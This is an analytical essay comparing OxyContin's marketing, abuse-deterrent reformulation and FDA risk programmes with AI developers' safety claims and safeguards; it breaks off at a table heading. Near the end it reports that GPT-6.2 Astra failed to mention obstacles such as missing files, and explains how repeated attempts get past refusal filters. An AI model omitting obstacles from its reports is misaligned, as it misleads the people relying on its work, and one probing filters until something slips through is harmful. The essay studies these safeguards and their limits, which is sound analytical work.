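A journal article can seem more trustworthy than a brochure, even when a sales representative hands it over. In June 2000 Purdue sent its entire sales force the article on the osteoarthritis trial. The article gave a reassuring account of withdrawal that left out possible cases. Purdue included a "marketing tip" that listed twelve key points and recommended the reprint for "achieving sales success".

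The article advised that patients on less than 60 mg a day could stop abruptly if their condition warranted it. But some representatives told doctors that these patients could always stop abruptly without withdrawal symptoms, and would not develop tolerance. Purdue staff received the list of eleven possible withdrawal cases on February 13, 2001. Between then and the end of June, Purdue distributed 10,615 copies of the article to certain representatives.

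Purdue also relied on older papers by independent researchers. The best known is a one-paragraph letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They looked at 11,882 patients who had received at least one narcotic and found four with well-documented addiction, according to *The opioid epidemic*. That is about one in 3,000. They concluded that addiction "is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *How a 101 word letter in an academic journal*.

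The letter was about people treated in hospital. It gave no information about people who took opioids at home for months or years, so it could not support a claim about long-term treatment of back pain or arthritis. It also counted only documented cases of addiction and would have missed any that nobody had recorded. It appeared 16 years before OxyContin went on sale.

Canadian researchers later found that the letter had been cited 608 times by the end of March 2017, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. Of these citations, 72% used the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin reached the market. The timing doesn't prove that Purdue caused the increase, since interest in treating pain was growing anyway. One citing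 publication described pain patients without a history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction", CBS News reported. The journal added an editor's note to the letter in 2017.

ProMarket describes another weak source for Purdue's claims, Perry and Heidrich's survey of how American burn units managed pain. The researchers sent questionnaires to 151 units and relied on what staff remembered. They used no diagnostic criteria for addiction and collected no patient data.

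The practice extended well beyond Purdue. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) traced 15 scientific articles through 3,666 documents released in opioid litigation. The industry used the articles to support five inaccurate claims, including that opioids are rarely addictive when a doctor prescribes them for pain and that no dose is too high. In a template letter for answering doctors' worries about addiction, Purdue cited Porter and Jick but misstated how long the patients had been treated.

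Another of the five claims concerned "pseudoaddiction", the idea that a patient who appears addicted may instead need more opioids for untreated pain. The idea began with a case report of one patient. In 2014 a network of clinicians who treat homeless people cited that report when it recommended ruling out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing a substance use disorder. A doctor could therefore have encountered the claim in advice from an organisation with no product to sell. The network may not have known how weak the evidence was.

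Some citations did not support any particular statement. In an application to FDA for another oxycodone product, Roxicodone, the manufacturer listed Porter and Jick among its references but did not discuss the letter in the text. Gupta and colleagues argue that such reference lists made claims look scientific. They selected the claims they considered influential and did not measure whether the articles changed prescribing. They also searched before documents from Purdue's bankruptcy settlement were released, so they probably missed relevant company material.

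### FDA's advertising letters

Manufacturers had to send FDA their promotional material when they first used it, but generally did not need approval beforehand. FDA received about 34,000 pieces in 2001, and in fiscal year 2002 it had 39 staff positions to oversee advertising for all prescription drugs. That is almost 900 pieces per position.

Promotional material could easily escape FDA review. In 1998 Purdue began distributing 15,000 copies of a promotional video, *I Got My Life Back*, in which a doctor stated that opioids cause addiction in less than 1% of patients. FDA has said this figure was unsubstantiated. Purdue did not submit the video to FDA and later called this an oversight. It submitted a second version in February 2001, but FDA did not review it until October 2002, after GAO asked about it. Purdue had stopped distributing its videos more than a year earlier, but nobody had collected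 the copies already in circulation.

FDA first cited Purdue for an OxyContin advertisement in a May 2000 letter about an ad in a medical journal. The ad implied that researchers had studied the drug in all types of arthritis, when they had studied it only in osteoarthritis. It also suggested OxyContin as a first treatment without substantial evidence, and promoted it for elderly patients without giving the risks that applied to them. Purdue agreed to stop using the ad. At a Senate hearing in February 2002, an FDA official could point to only this letter about OxyContin advertising, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *OxyContin marketing tactics under attack*.

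FDA's second letter, the *Warning Letter* of January 17, 2003, was more serious. It concerned two advertisements that ran in *JAMA* the previous October and November. One showed a man fishing with a boy under the headline "There can be life with relief". FDA found that the advertisements "grossly overstate the safety profile of OxyContin" because their main text did not disclose the drug's potential for abuse or its potentially fatal risks.

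Purdue had printed the boxed warning in a separate summary that accompanied each advertisement. The FDA said this was not enough, because under its rules accurate information in one part of an advertisement does not correct a misleading impression in another. The advertisements also called respiratory depression "the most serious risk" without warning that it could kill. A doctor could reasonably have assumed that the main text covered the worst dangers.

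According to Brillient, Purdue called the advertisements "the result of an honest misunderstanding" about how to present warnings. It suspended them and published a corrected version that drew attention to FDA's letter. The first of the two advertisements had appeared three and a half months before the letter.

FDA's second citation came only after sales had reached $1.5 billion a year. GAO's sales figures, which differ slightly from those in Brillient's report, show how far the drug had spread by each stage:

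| Year | OxyContin sales, $ million | Events in its marketing |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 45 | Purdue tells FDA it has deleted the "peaks and valleys" claim |
| 1997 | 125 | Staff decide not to correct doctors' belief that oxycodone is weaker than morphine |
| 1998 | 286 | Purdue distributes the unsubmitted video and trains managers with the redrawn graph |
| 1999 | 555 | New representatives draw their own graphs in training |
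| 2000 | 982 | FDA sends its first advertising letter |
| 2001 | 1,355 | FDA strengthens the label's warnings |
| 2002 | 1,537 | The two *JAMA* advertisements appear |

### The 2007 plea and penalties

In May 2007, Purdue pleaded guilty to felony misbranding. The offence ran from December 1995 to June 2001, so the conviction came almost six years after it ended. The maximum criminal fine was $500,000. According to Jones's *Opinion and Order*, most of the $600 million in the plea agreement came from other terms: $276.1 million in forfeiture, $160 million to settle federal and state claims, and at least $130 million for private claims.

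Three executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and agreed to pay $34.5 million between them. The law allowed them to be convicted because they had been responsible for the business, even without proof that they knew about the misbranding. Jones called the question of prison "a close one" but decided against it because the government had not proved that they knew. The executives received three years of probation and 400 hours of community service.

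Brownlee told the Senate that the $600 million penalty equalled 90% of Purdue's profit on OxyContin during the offence. It was about a fifth of Purdue's $2.8 billion in revenue from the drug over roughly the same period. The penalty left Purdue with some of the profit from those years, though a company weighing the risk in 1996 could not have known how large the penalty would be.

The plea established that Purdue had made false and misleading claims, but not how many prescriptions those claims caused. Purdue pointed out that doctors might have chosen OxyContin for other reasons, such as its twelve-hour dosing, and courts had repeatedly found that injured patients could not prove that the misbranding had harmed them. OxyContin also went on sale when medical organisations were urging doctors to treat pain more actively. Between 1997 and 2002, the share of prescriptions for Duragesic, a competing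 fentanyl patch, that were for non-cancer pain rose from 46% to 72%.

Even so, OxyContin prescriptions for such pain grew from about 670,000 to 6.2 million a year over the same period, and Purdue had built its campaign around that market. Representatives' assurances about addiction probably had some effect, since they addressed the worry doctors had raised in 1995, but the available evidence can't separate that effect from the others.

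### AI developers' public claims

AI companies also describe their products in several places, and the most cautious description is often in a technical document that few customers read. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on social media that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" with ChatGPT and would relax some restrictions. Later that month OpenAI published test results showing that, in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its latest model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for an earlier version.

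Altman's statement is defensible if "mitigate" means "reduce", since the results had improved. But someone who took it to mean "solve" would not have expected the model to fall short in 9% of those test conversations. The failure rate in ordinary use was probably much lower. OpenAI also published the figures within weeks, whereas prosecutors had to obtain Purdue's extraction test and internal emails.

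Regulators have acted against several AI companies over claims about accuracy. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. That year the FTC also finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text, because its developer had trained it on academic writing. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

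An earlier case involved a claim closer to safety. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a rate of less than one in 100,000 for "severe hallucinations", meaning seriously wrong output. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied. A hospital that believed the figure might have checked the summaries less carefully.

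### California's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53 addresses safety claims more directly by prohibiting frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The rule does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties.

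The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through specified routes such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Opioids mostly harmed people one at a time. If a chatbot did the same, a misleading statement about that danger would probably fall outside this rule, however many people the chatbot harmed in total, and regulators would have to rely on general consumer protection law.

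In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project argued that this level required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

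OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The complaint was an advocacy group's allegation, not a finding by a court or regulator. To judge it, the attorney general would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised, and then whether OpenAI's reading of the framework was reasonable.

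## Safety features that block one route to harm

In 2010, three years after its guilty plea, Purdue replaced the original OxyContin with a tablet that was much harder to crush. The new tablet contains polyethylene oxide, an inactive polymer that makes it hard when dry and turns it into a gel when wet, according to MDedge's *Reworked OxyContin fails to cut overall opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. The hardness hinders snorting and the gel hinders injecting, but neither makes a difference to a person who swallows the tablet whole.

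Abuse-deterrent formulations are opioid products designed to make this kind of tampering harder or less rewarding. The first in the United States was a 1982 version of the painkiller Talwin, to which the manufacturer added naloxone, a drug that blocks the high from injecting. Misuse fell steeply afterwards, but heroin was also becoming cheaper. DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* that it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the new version. Researchers later had the same difficulty isolating the effect of reformulated OxyContin.

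### What the studies of the new tablet measured

The FDA approved the tablet in April 2010 without new trials of pain relief or safety, because people absorbed oxycodone from it much as they did from the original. Patients who swallowed it whole could therefore expect the same pain relief, but not a lower risk of addiction.

FDA's advisers saw part of this gap before approval. In *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems*, Wolfe (2020) quotes a December 2009 agency summary stating that people who misuse the drug by taking more tablets intact "would not be provided with any protection from overdose". Wolfe, a physician with the consumer group Public Citizen, was testifying to a later panel of FDA advisers.

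Laboratory technicians tried to crush, break and dissolve both the new tablet and the original with a range of tools and solvents. Such tests can compare two products precisely, but they can't show how long a determined person would keep trying or what that person would do after giving up.

In a drug-liking study, researchers recruited 30 people who used opioids recreationally and had snorted drugs before. Each snorted several preparations, including a placebo, without knowing which was which, and rated the effect from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The average peak rating was 80 for the finely crushed new tablet and 94 for the crushed original. When the researchers asked whether they would take the drug again, the averages were 64 and 90. The new tablet was clearly less attractive, but people still liked it, and about 43% of those who tried both rated it at least as high as the original.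 None of the participants was dependent on opioids, and someone in withdrawal may care much less about how pleasant a dose is.

Field studies measure what happens after a product goes on sale, using surveys, calls to poison centres or insurance records. They come closest to measuring the outcomes that matter, but their results also reflect other changes in drug use, policing and prescribing over the same years.

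No study of these kinds measured how often people became addicted by swallowing whole tablets. That would have required following patients who never tampered with either version and counting new cases of addiction. This matters because swallowing several intact tablets is the most common form of opioid abuse, as FDA (2018) told its advisers. The agency added that abuse-deterrent products had not yet been shown to deter it and were not less addictive. An opioid tablet has to release its drug to relieve pain, so no coating or polymer can remove this route entirely.

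### The 2013 label and the block on generics

The first label of the new OxyContin tablet did not describe it as abuse-deterrent. In April 2013, FDA allowed Purdue to add that the tablet's properties "are expected to" make injecting difficult and reduce snorting. FDA had also reviewed field data, but the label included only the laboratory and drug-liking results, according to Citeline's *OxyContin's Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible*.

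This was a much better claim than the 1995 sentence about delayed absorption. It named the routes it covered and described the studies behind it. The label also warned that people could still abuse the drug by those routes and by mouth, and that its abuse liability was similar to that of other opioids. A doctor who read the whole passage would have been accurately informed.

On the same day, the agency decided that the original tablet's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, because it relieved pain only as well as the reformulated tablet but was easier to abuse. FDA (2013) announced that the agency would therefore approve no generic copies of the original. The decision made sense for safety, since cheap copies would have brought the crushable tablet back, but it also protected Purdue from competition.

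Purdue had been thinking about such protection for years. DiMario and colleagues analysed more than 80 internal documents from 1996 to 2010. In January 2004, a court ruled that Purdue could not enforce its OxyContin patents against Endo, which wanted to sell a generic version. The consulting firm McKinsey then advised Purdue to cut most of its drug research but keep working on an "abuse-resistant" OxyContin, with projected peak US sales of about $2.9 billion. A year later, a McKinsey consultant wrote that a reformulated tablet would not keep generics off the market unless the FDA required all oxycodone products to resist abuse. Purdue won its appeal in 2006 and, according to DiMario and colleagues, let the project slow down until new rules made it worthwhile.

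The evidence of a commercial motive is strong, but the account of the delay calls for some caution. The archive is incomplete, as DiMario and colleagues acknowledge. FDA's 2009 summary also refers to an earlier, rejected application for the new tablet, so Purdue had not abandoned the work. FDA rejected that application partly because Purdue planned to keep selling the 60 and 80 mg tablets in the old form under the same name. The agency feared that doctors would assume the strongest tablets had the new protection too.

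Purdue stood to gain from the label whether or not the tablet reduced addiction or overdose, which is a reason to examine the wording of the claim. Purdue's motive is not evidence that the tablet was easy to crush.

### From a withdrawn claim to the 2020 votes

In October 2014 Purdue asked FDA to let it promote the tablet's benefits more strongly in the label. The agency planned a public meeting of its advisers for July 2015 and gave Purdue its briefing papers in June. Purdue then withdrew the request, and FDA cancelled the meeting. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Purdue expected the discussion to go badly. As Brillient points out, the cancellation meant that nobody discussed the supporting studies in public.

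The FDA ordered further studies in 2016, and Purdue submitted the last of them in September 2019. In September 2020, more than ten years after the tablet's approval, a panel of advisers met to consider four field studies.

| Who or what the study covered | Result for OxyContin | FDA reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 66,897 assessments of people under evaluation for drug use or entering treatment | Injecting and snorting fell by up to 52% relative to other opioids | Non-oral abuse fell, but the evidence on overall abuse was not compelling |
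| 308,465 calls to poison centres | Calls about intentional exposure fell by up to 28% | The fall may reflect wider trends |
| 63,528 people entering methadone clinics or other treatment | Abuse fell by up to 27% relative to other opioids | Mixed and not compelling |
| Insurance records of 297,836 patients on OxyContin and 659,673 on other opioids | No evidence of a change in overdoses | No demonstrated reduction in overdose risk |

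The panel voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced abuse by routes other than swallowing. It voted 26 to 2 against finding that overall abuse of OxyContin had fallen, and 26 to 1, with one abstention, against finding that overdoses had fallen. The overdose vote meant that Purdue's studies had not shown an effect on overdoses, though the tablet may still have had one.

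Much else had changed since 2010. States had closed "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions freely, and opened more treatment centres. Opioid prescriptions overall fell by 41% between 2012 and 2019. Doctors may also have kept the new OxyContin for patients they already worried about, which would make the tablet look worse than it was. MDedge reported that even those who voted yes on snorting and injecting mostly rated the evidence as moderate at best.

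Purdue argued that overdoses had fallen among patients who took OxyContin and no other opioid. FDA staff agreed but said such patients were uncommon, according to Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020). The result may hold for that group, but it can't support a claim about OxyContin patients in general. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a Public Citizen newsletter, quotes the agency's reviewers as finding it "unclear" whether the new tablet had reduced overdoses or had a net public health benefit.

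The reduction in injecting and snorting is still worth having. Injecting crushed tablets can spread HIV and hepatitis and damage the heart valves, and both injecting and snorting deliver a large dose quickly. The new tablet may also have prevented accidents, such as a carer crushing a tablet onto food for a patient who had trouble swallowing.

### The evidence on heroin

American deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014, after more than a decade of little change. The new OxyContin tablet is an obvious possible cause, because people who could no longer snort or inject OxyContin might have bought heroin instead. But the new tablet replaced the old one nationwide at once, so researchers had no unaffected state for comparison.

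Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. If the new OxyContin tablet pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common, and they did. Before 2010, the two groups of states had nearly the same level and trend of heroin deaths. For every percentage point by which the new tablet reduced OxyContin misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. In a state of 10 million, a fall of half a point would mean roughly 50,000 fewer people misusing OxyContin and about 155 more heroin deaths a year.

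Alpert and colleagues calculated that the new OxyContin tablet may explain up to 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths. The results held when they left out Florida, which had cracked down on pill mills at about the same time. Earlier OxyContin misuse predicted the growth in heroin deaths, but painkiller misuse in general did not, so a broader change in opioid policy is a less likely explanation.

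Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for when each trend changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, when Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. They concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new tablet prevented. In a small survey cited by Alpert and colleagues, 33% of 153 OxyContin users said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had switched to heroin. That is about 35 people, too few for a national estimate, but it confirms that some users switched.

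Wolff, Dowd and colleagues (2020), a team that included four FDA employees, came to a different conclusion in *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin on prescription pain*. They used national survey data on 81,400 adults who had misused painkillers before the change. About 17,000 had misused OxyContin, and the rest had misused only other painkillers. After 2010, relative to the other group, the OxyContin group's odds of misusing any painkiller fell by 21% and their odds of trying heroin for the first time fell by 58%. There was no significant difference in heroin use overall. Wolff and colleagues suggest that cheaper heroin and the spread of fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, may explain the deaths instead.

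This is a serious challenge, because the state comparisons can't show that the people who died had ever taken OxyContin. But the survey left out people who were homeless or in institutions, who may be among the most likely to use heroin. It also counted anyone who had ever misused OxyContin, including people who had done so once, years earlier, and had little reason to react to a new tablet. The result for heroin use is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.70 to 1.48, so the data are about as consistent with a 30% fall in the odds of using heroin as with a 48% rise.

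Other studies also disagree. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites studies that date the move to heroin before 2010. DiNardi found that where OxyContin misuse had been one percentage point more common, teenagers became 1.7 points less likely to report ever using heroin after the reformulation. In *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates*, however, Zhao and Sun (2026) used the same kind of state comparison as Alpert and colleagues and linked the new tablet to more drug arrests and vehicle thefts.

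The findings are easier to reconcile if the tablet's effect depended on whether someone was already dependent on opioids. People who were not yet dependent may have lost interest when the tablets became hard to crush, which would fit the results on teenagers and first-time heroin use. People who were already dependent needed an opioid every day, so they had more reason to look for another. The new tablet probably contributed to heroin deaths, given the timing and the pattern across states, though 80% is an upper estimate. FDA's advisers also thought in 2020 that some substitution had probably occurred.

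### Opana ER and the move to injection

In 2010, Endo applied to sell a crush-resistant version of its extended-release opioid, Opana ER. FDA rejected the application in January 2011 because people could still defeat the protection. The agency approved the tablet that December, judging that its benefits outweighed its risks, but did not let Endo call it abuse-deterrent. Endo then asked FDA to rule that the company had withdrawn the original tablet for safety reasons. FDA refused in 2013 and warned of the "troubling possibility" that a growing share of misuse was by injection.

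By 2015 federal health officials had linked outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C to people injecting Opana ER. People who had once snorted the drug were injecting it instead. The effect was short and each tablet was expensive, so they injected often and shared equipment. In March 2017 FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the tablet's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, and in June the agency asked Endo to take it off the market. Brillient notes that FDA had never before sought to remove a marketed opioid painkiller because of the public health consequences of its abuse.

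This case is in some ways clearer than the heroin case, because health officials could trace infections to the product. A study that measured only snorting would have shown a success. The FDA was right to refuse the claim, but refusing it did not prevent the outbreaks, because the danger came from how people used the tablet.

### What people took "abuse-deterrent" to mean

A busy doctor may remember the term "abuse-deterrent" and forget the paragraph explaining its limits. At the 2020 meeting, the pain and addiction specialist Michael Sprintz warned that such products could give physicians "a false sense of security". Some advisers preferred "crush resistant", which describes the tablet without implying anything about how the person taking it will behave.

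Purdue's Canadian company made stronger claims for the new tablet than the American label did. It introduced the tablet in Canada as OxyNEO in 2012, when its patent on the original expired. A brochure described OxyNEO as "far safer", with an asterisk pointing to small print stating that the clinical significance of the results was not yet established. Purdue also ran eight advertisements in a Canadian medical journal in 2014 promoting the drug as a recommended first choice for severe pain, according to Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*.

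By then, six companies were making generic versions of the old tablet in Canada, and Parliament debated whether to require abuse-deterrent designs. Supporters argued that the designs would keep legitimate patients supplied while making tablets less useful to criminals. Opponents doubted that the designs worked and distrusted Purdue, which stood to regain its market. In 2014 a Senate committee recommended making abuse deterrence a condition of approval for all prescription opioids with abuse potential. Health Canada proposed regulations in 2015, but a new government dropped them in 2016, and a private member's bill failed the following year.

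Eisenkraft Klein and colleagues point out that most Canadian opioid deaths did not involve snorting or injecting tablets. Even a perfect crush-resistant tablet could therefore have prevented only a minority of them. Some politicians still discussed requiring such tablets as a major answer to the crisis.

FDA has found more careful ways to word such claims. It assesses each route separately. In one study of Arymo ER, an extended-release morphine tablet, people who took a tampered version by mouth liked the drug less but were not significantly less willing to take it again. FDA allowed claims about injecting and snorting but none about swallowing. The label of another opioid, Apadaz, reports that its abuse-deterrent features failed their tests, so a doctor who has heard of the design can learn that it didn't work.

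### AI safeguards and their tests

Many AI mitigations also block a particular route to harm, and their names can suggest more than their tests measure.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, either by giving it examples in which refusal is the right answer or by rewarding it for refusing. Testers then send dangerous requests and count the refusals. They usually send harmless requests too, to check that the model will still answer questions such as how to store bleach safely. The test measures only how often the model declined those dangerous requests, though the name "refusal training" suggests a model that won't help with dangerous work. The training generally leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, much as the new OxyContin tablet still held all its oxycodone. Outside testers have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards of released models.

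Filters are separate from the model. An input filter checks a request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Developers report the share of dangerous messages a filter catches and the share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake. Even when the catch rate is high, a dangerous person who keeps trying can have a good chance of success, which a customer may not realize. Suppose a filter stops 98% of dangerous requests, and someone makes 50 attempts, each with an independent 2% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A developer can lower that chance by closing accounts after a few blocked requests, but a test of single messages would not measure that protection.

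If 100 of a million daily requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 98% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones will stop 98 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Blocking that many harmless requests gives the developer a commercial reason to loosen the filter after the published test, so the published catch rate is informative only if it was measured at the setting in use.

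Data filtering acts earlier than the other methods. The developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model has less chance to learn it. Testers can then test the model on the subject and compare its score with that of a model trained on the full data. This is the closest AI equivalent to taking the drug out of the tablet, and it could still help if somebody removed the safeguards around the model. But "filtered" describes only the training data. A model that can search the web may find the missing information there, or a user may paste it into the conversation. A test without web search or pasted documents measures what the model remembers, so the developer would need a second test that includes them to learn what the model can do with that help.

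Product instructions are text that a developer gives the model along with each user's request, such as an order to report any file it could not open. They take little work to write, and a developer can change them in minutes without retraining the model. They work only if the model follows them, and only in the products where the developer has included them.

### Omissions by GPT-6.2 Astra outside Codex

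OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes a safeguard of this last kind. In two tests, the new models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and reports that they substantially reduce these omissions.

The omissions could do damage. Suppose a manager asks the model to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. If the model totals the other eleven months without mentioning the gap, the manager may report a fall in sales that never happened.

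OpenAI's finding applies to GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex with the new instructions, and doesn't show that the model itself has become more forthcoming. If another company builds an accounting tool on the same model, the tool won't have those instructions unless the company adds them or writes similar ones. Customers who have heard that OpenAI fixed the problem would have no easy way to know that the fix was in a different product.

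OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that the new models did worse on these tests and for naming the product in which the instructions apply. Users of other products would benefit from seeing the omission rates without any special instructions, with the Codex instructions, and with the brief instructions an outside company typically writes. If the rate were low only with the Codex instructions, OpenAI could recommend that wording to every company that builds on the model, or train the behaviour into the next version.

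The same distinction applies to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which share an underlying model but differ in some of their safeguards. A test of Fable's filters evaluates a product, and its result provides little evidence about Mythos users who work without those filters.

### Displacement to other models

If one model refuses a request, the person can try another. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. A developer can shape those weights through refusal training or by filtering the training data, but it cannot force people who run a copy to use its separate filters or product instructions.

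Suppose a new filter stops 1,000 people a month from getting help with fraudulent emails, but 700 of them get the same help from another company's model. The developer would record 1,000 blocked attempts, but only 300 people would have gone without help. The developer could accurately publish the first figure but couldn't find the second, because it can't see what people do on other systems.

Displacement from one AI model to another may be less harmful than the move from OxyContin to heroin. Heroin was often more dangerous than the tablets it replaced, whereas someone who leaves a leading AI model may have to settle for a weaker one. Many people who try to misuse a chatbot also have no need comparable to opioid dependence, and may give up when blocked. A safeguard on the most capable model could therefore prevent a good deal of harm, at least until models without it catch up. If they caught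 up in six months, the safeguard would only delay harm, but the delay could give banks or hospitals time to prepare.

Researchers would have to measure how much displacement occurs. Alpert and colleagues could detect the shift to heroin because death records covered every state and every drug, including those Purdue did not make. For fraudulent emails, the nearest equivalent would be reports from banks and victims, which would cover fraud committed with any model.

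## Risk programmes and studies promised for after approval

Researchers can answer some questions about a drug only after ordinary patients start taking it, such as how often it causes rare harms or what happens in the fifth year of use. If FDA waited for all of that evidence, people in severe pain would go without a drug that could help them. The agency therefore approves some drugs on the evidence it has and requires the manufacturer to manage the known risks and study the open questions.

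FDA loses bargaining power when it approves a drug. Before approval, the manufacturer can't sell the drug, so it has good reason to finish any study FDA asks for. Afterwards it earns money whether or not it finishes its studies, and a study that finds more harm than expected could cut its sales. FDA can still try to get the drug off the market, as it did with Opana ER, but that would disrupt the treatment of patients who rely on it.

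FDA got its main powers for this stage only in 2007, after OxyContin had been on sale for more than a decade. According to FDA, a law passed that year let it require safety studies after approval, safety changes to labels, and risk-management programmes called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS).

### How a REMS works

A simple REMS consists of a leaflet for patients, a plan for informing doctors, or both. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* describes stricter elements, such as patient registries, compulsory training for doctors and pharmacists, and rules that a pharmacy may dispense the drug only after seeing a particular test result. In May 2023, 63 drugs or classes of drugs had a REMS, and 59 of these programmes included stricter elements.

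The manufacturer develops and runs the programme, and FDA approves it. The manufacturer also gathers the evidence on whether the programme works and regularly reports it to FDA. This puts the work on the companies that profit from the drug, but FDA then judges a programme largely on data from the companies it is meant to regulate.

### Training for doctors who prescribe extended-release opioids

In 2012 FDA required the manufacturers of extended-release and long-acting opioids to offer doctors free training in safe prescribing, but doctors did not have to take it. Heyward, Olson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Extended-Release/Long-Acting Opioid Prescribing REMS Program*, reviewed 9,739 pages of FDA documents on the programme's first five years. They requested the documents in September 2012 and received the first ones in May 2018, so for most of that time outsiders could not check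 how the programme was doing.

FDA wanted 60% of the 320,000 prescribers of these drugs to complete a course by 2016, but only 88,316 (27.6%) did. The manufacturers promised a publicity campaign after the second year but had not run it by the fifth. The courses mostly followed FDA's outline. In each round of audits, 69% to 90% of the courses audited met every requirement, and the rest failed because of undisclosed or unresolved financial conflicts of interest.

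The number of doctors trained measures activity, but the programme's purpose was to reduce addiction, overdose and death. Training can do that only if doctors learn something new and then prescribe differently, so FDA and the manufacturers also tried to measure doctors' knowledge and prescribing.

In a survey after four years, trained prescribers answered 85% of questions correctly, compared with 80% for the untrained group. Only about 3% of those invited completed the survey, and nobody had tested them before the training. More careful prescribers may have been more likely to choose to take a course. A third of the supposedly untrained group said they had taken one, which could have hidden part of a real benefit.

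The prescribing data were no clearer. Prescriptions for the drugs in the programme fell by 6.9%, but those for immediate-release opioids, which the programme did not cover, fell by 15.6%. Fatal overdoses involving extended-release opioids also fell in several datasets. FDA's reviewers thought other policies had probably caused the fall in harm, because states and insurers were restricting opioids at the same time.

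After the third year, FDA suggested a better study that would compare trained and untrained doctors' prescribing before and after the training. Suppose trained doctors cut the share of patients they started on a high dose from 20% to 14%, while similar untrained doctors cut it from 20% to 17%. The training could then account for about three of the six percentage points, because the other three would probably have happened without it. By the fifth year, the manufacturers had not done such a study.

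FDA then changed the purpose of the safety data. It wrote that the goal was to monitor trends in misuse and harm, and "not to assess the impact of the REMS". It also asked the manufacturers to stop comparing safety before and after the programme began. In the same review, it said it could not determine whether the programme was meeting its goal. FDA and the manufacturers had agreed on eight measures, but FDA had been able to evaluate only two, the number of people trained and the audits of the courses, both of which measure activity.

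Two members of Heyward's team had ties to the opioid litigation, one as an unpaid witness for a city and the other through a consultancy that worked for plaintiffs. Their main conclusion still matches FDA's. Pink Sheet's *Opioid REMS* reported that the agency saw little evidence that the programme had changed safety outcomes, though the data did not show that it had failed either. In 2018 FDA extended the programme to all opioid painkillers for outpatients, and to nurses and pharmacists, according to its *New Safety Measures Announced for Extended-release and Long-acting Opioids*. The extension made sense if training worked, which five years of reports had not shown.

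### Five years of warnings about fast-acting fentanyl

FDA set much stricter rules for fentanyl lozenges, sprays and tablets that dissolve in the mouth. These products are for sudden flares of cancer pain in people whose bodies are already used to opioids. In anyone else, any dose could dangerously slow breathing. From March 2012, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a programme and confirm that they understood the risks.

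In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues used 4,877 pages of FDA documents to reconstruct what the agency learned and when. A year into the programme, 87% of the prescribers surveyed knew that the opioid products were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance. A reviewer who saw only that figure would have thought the programme was going well.

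| Manufacturers' report | Evidence on prescribing | FDA's response |
|---|---|---|
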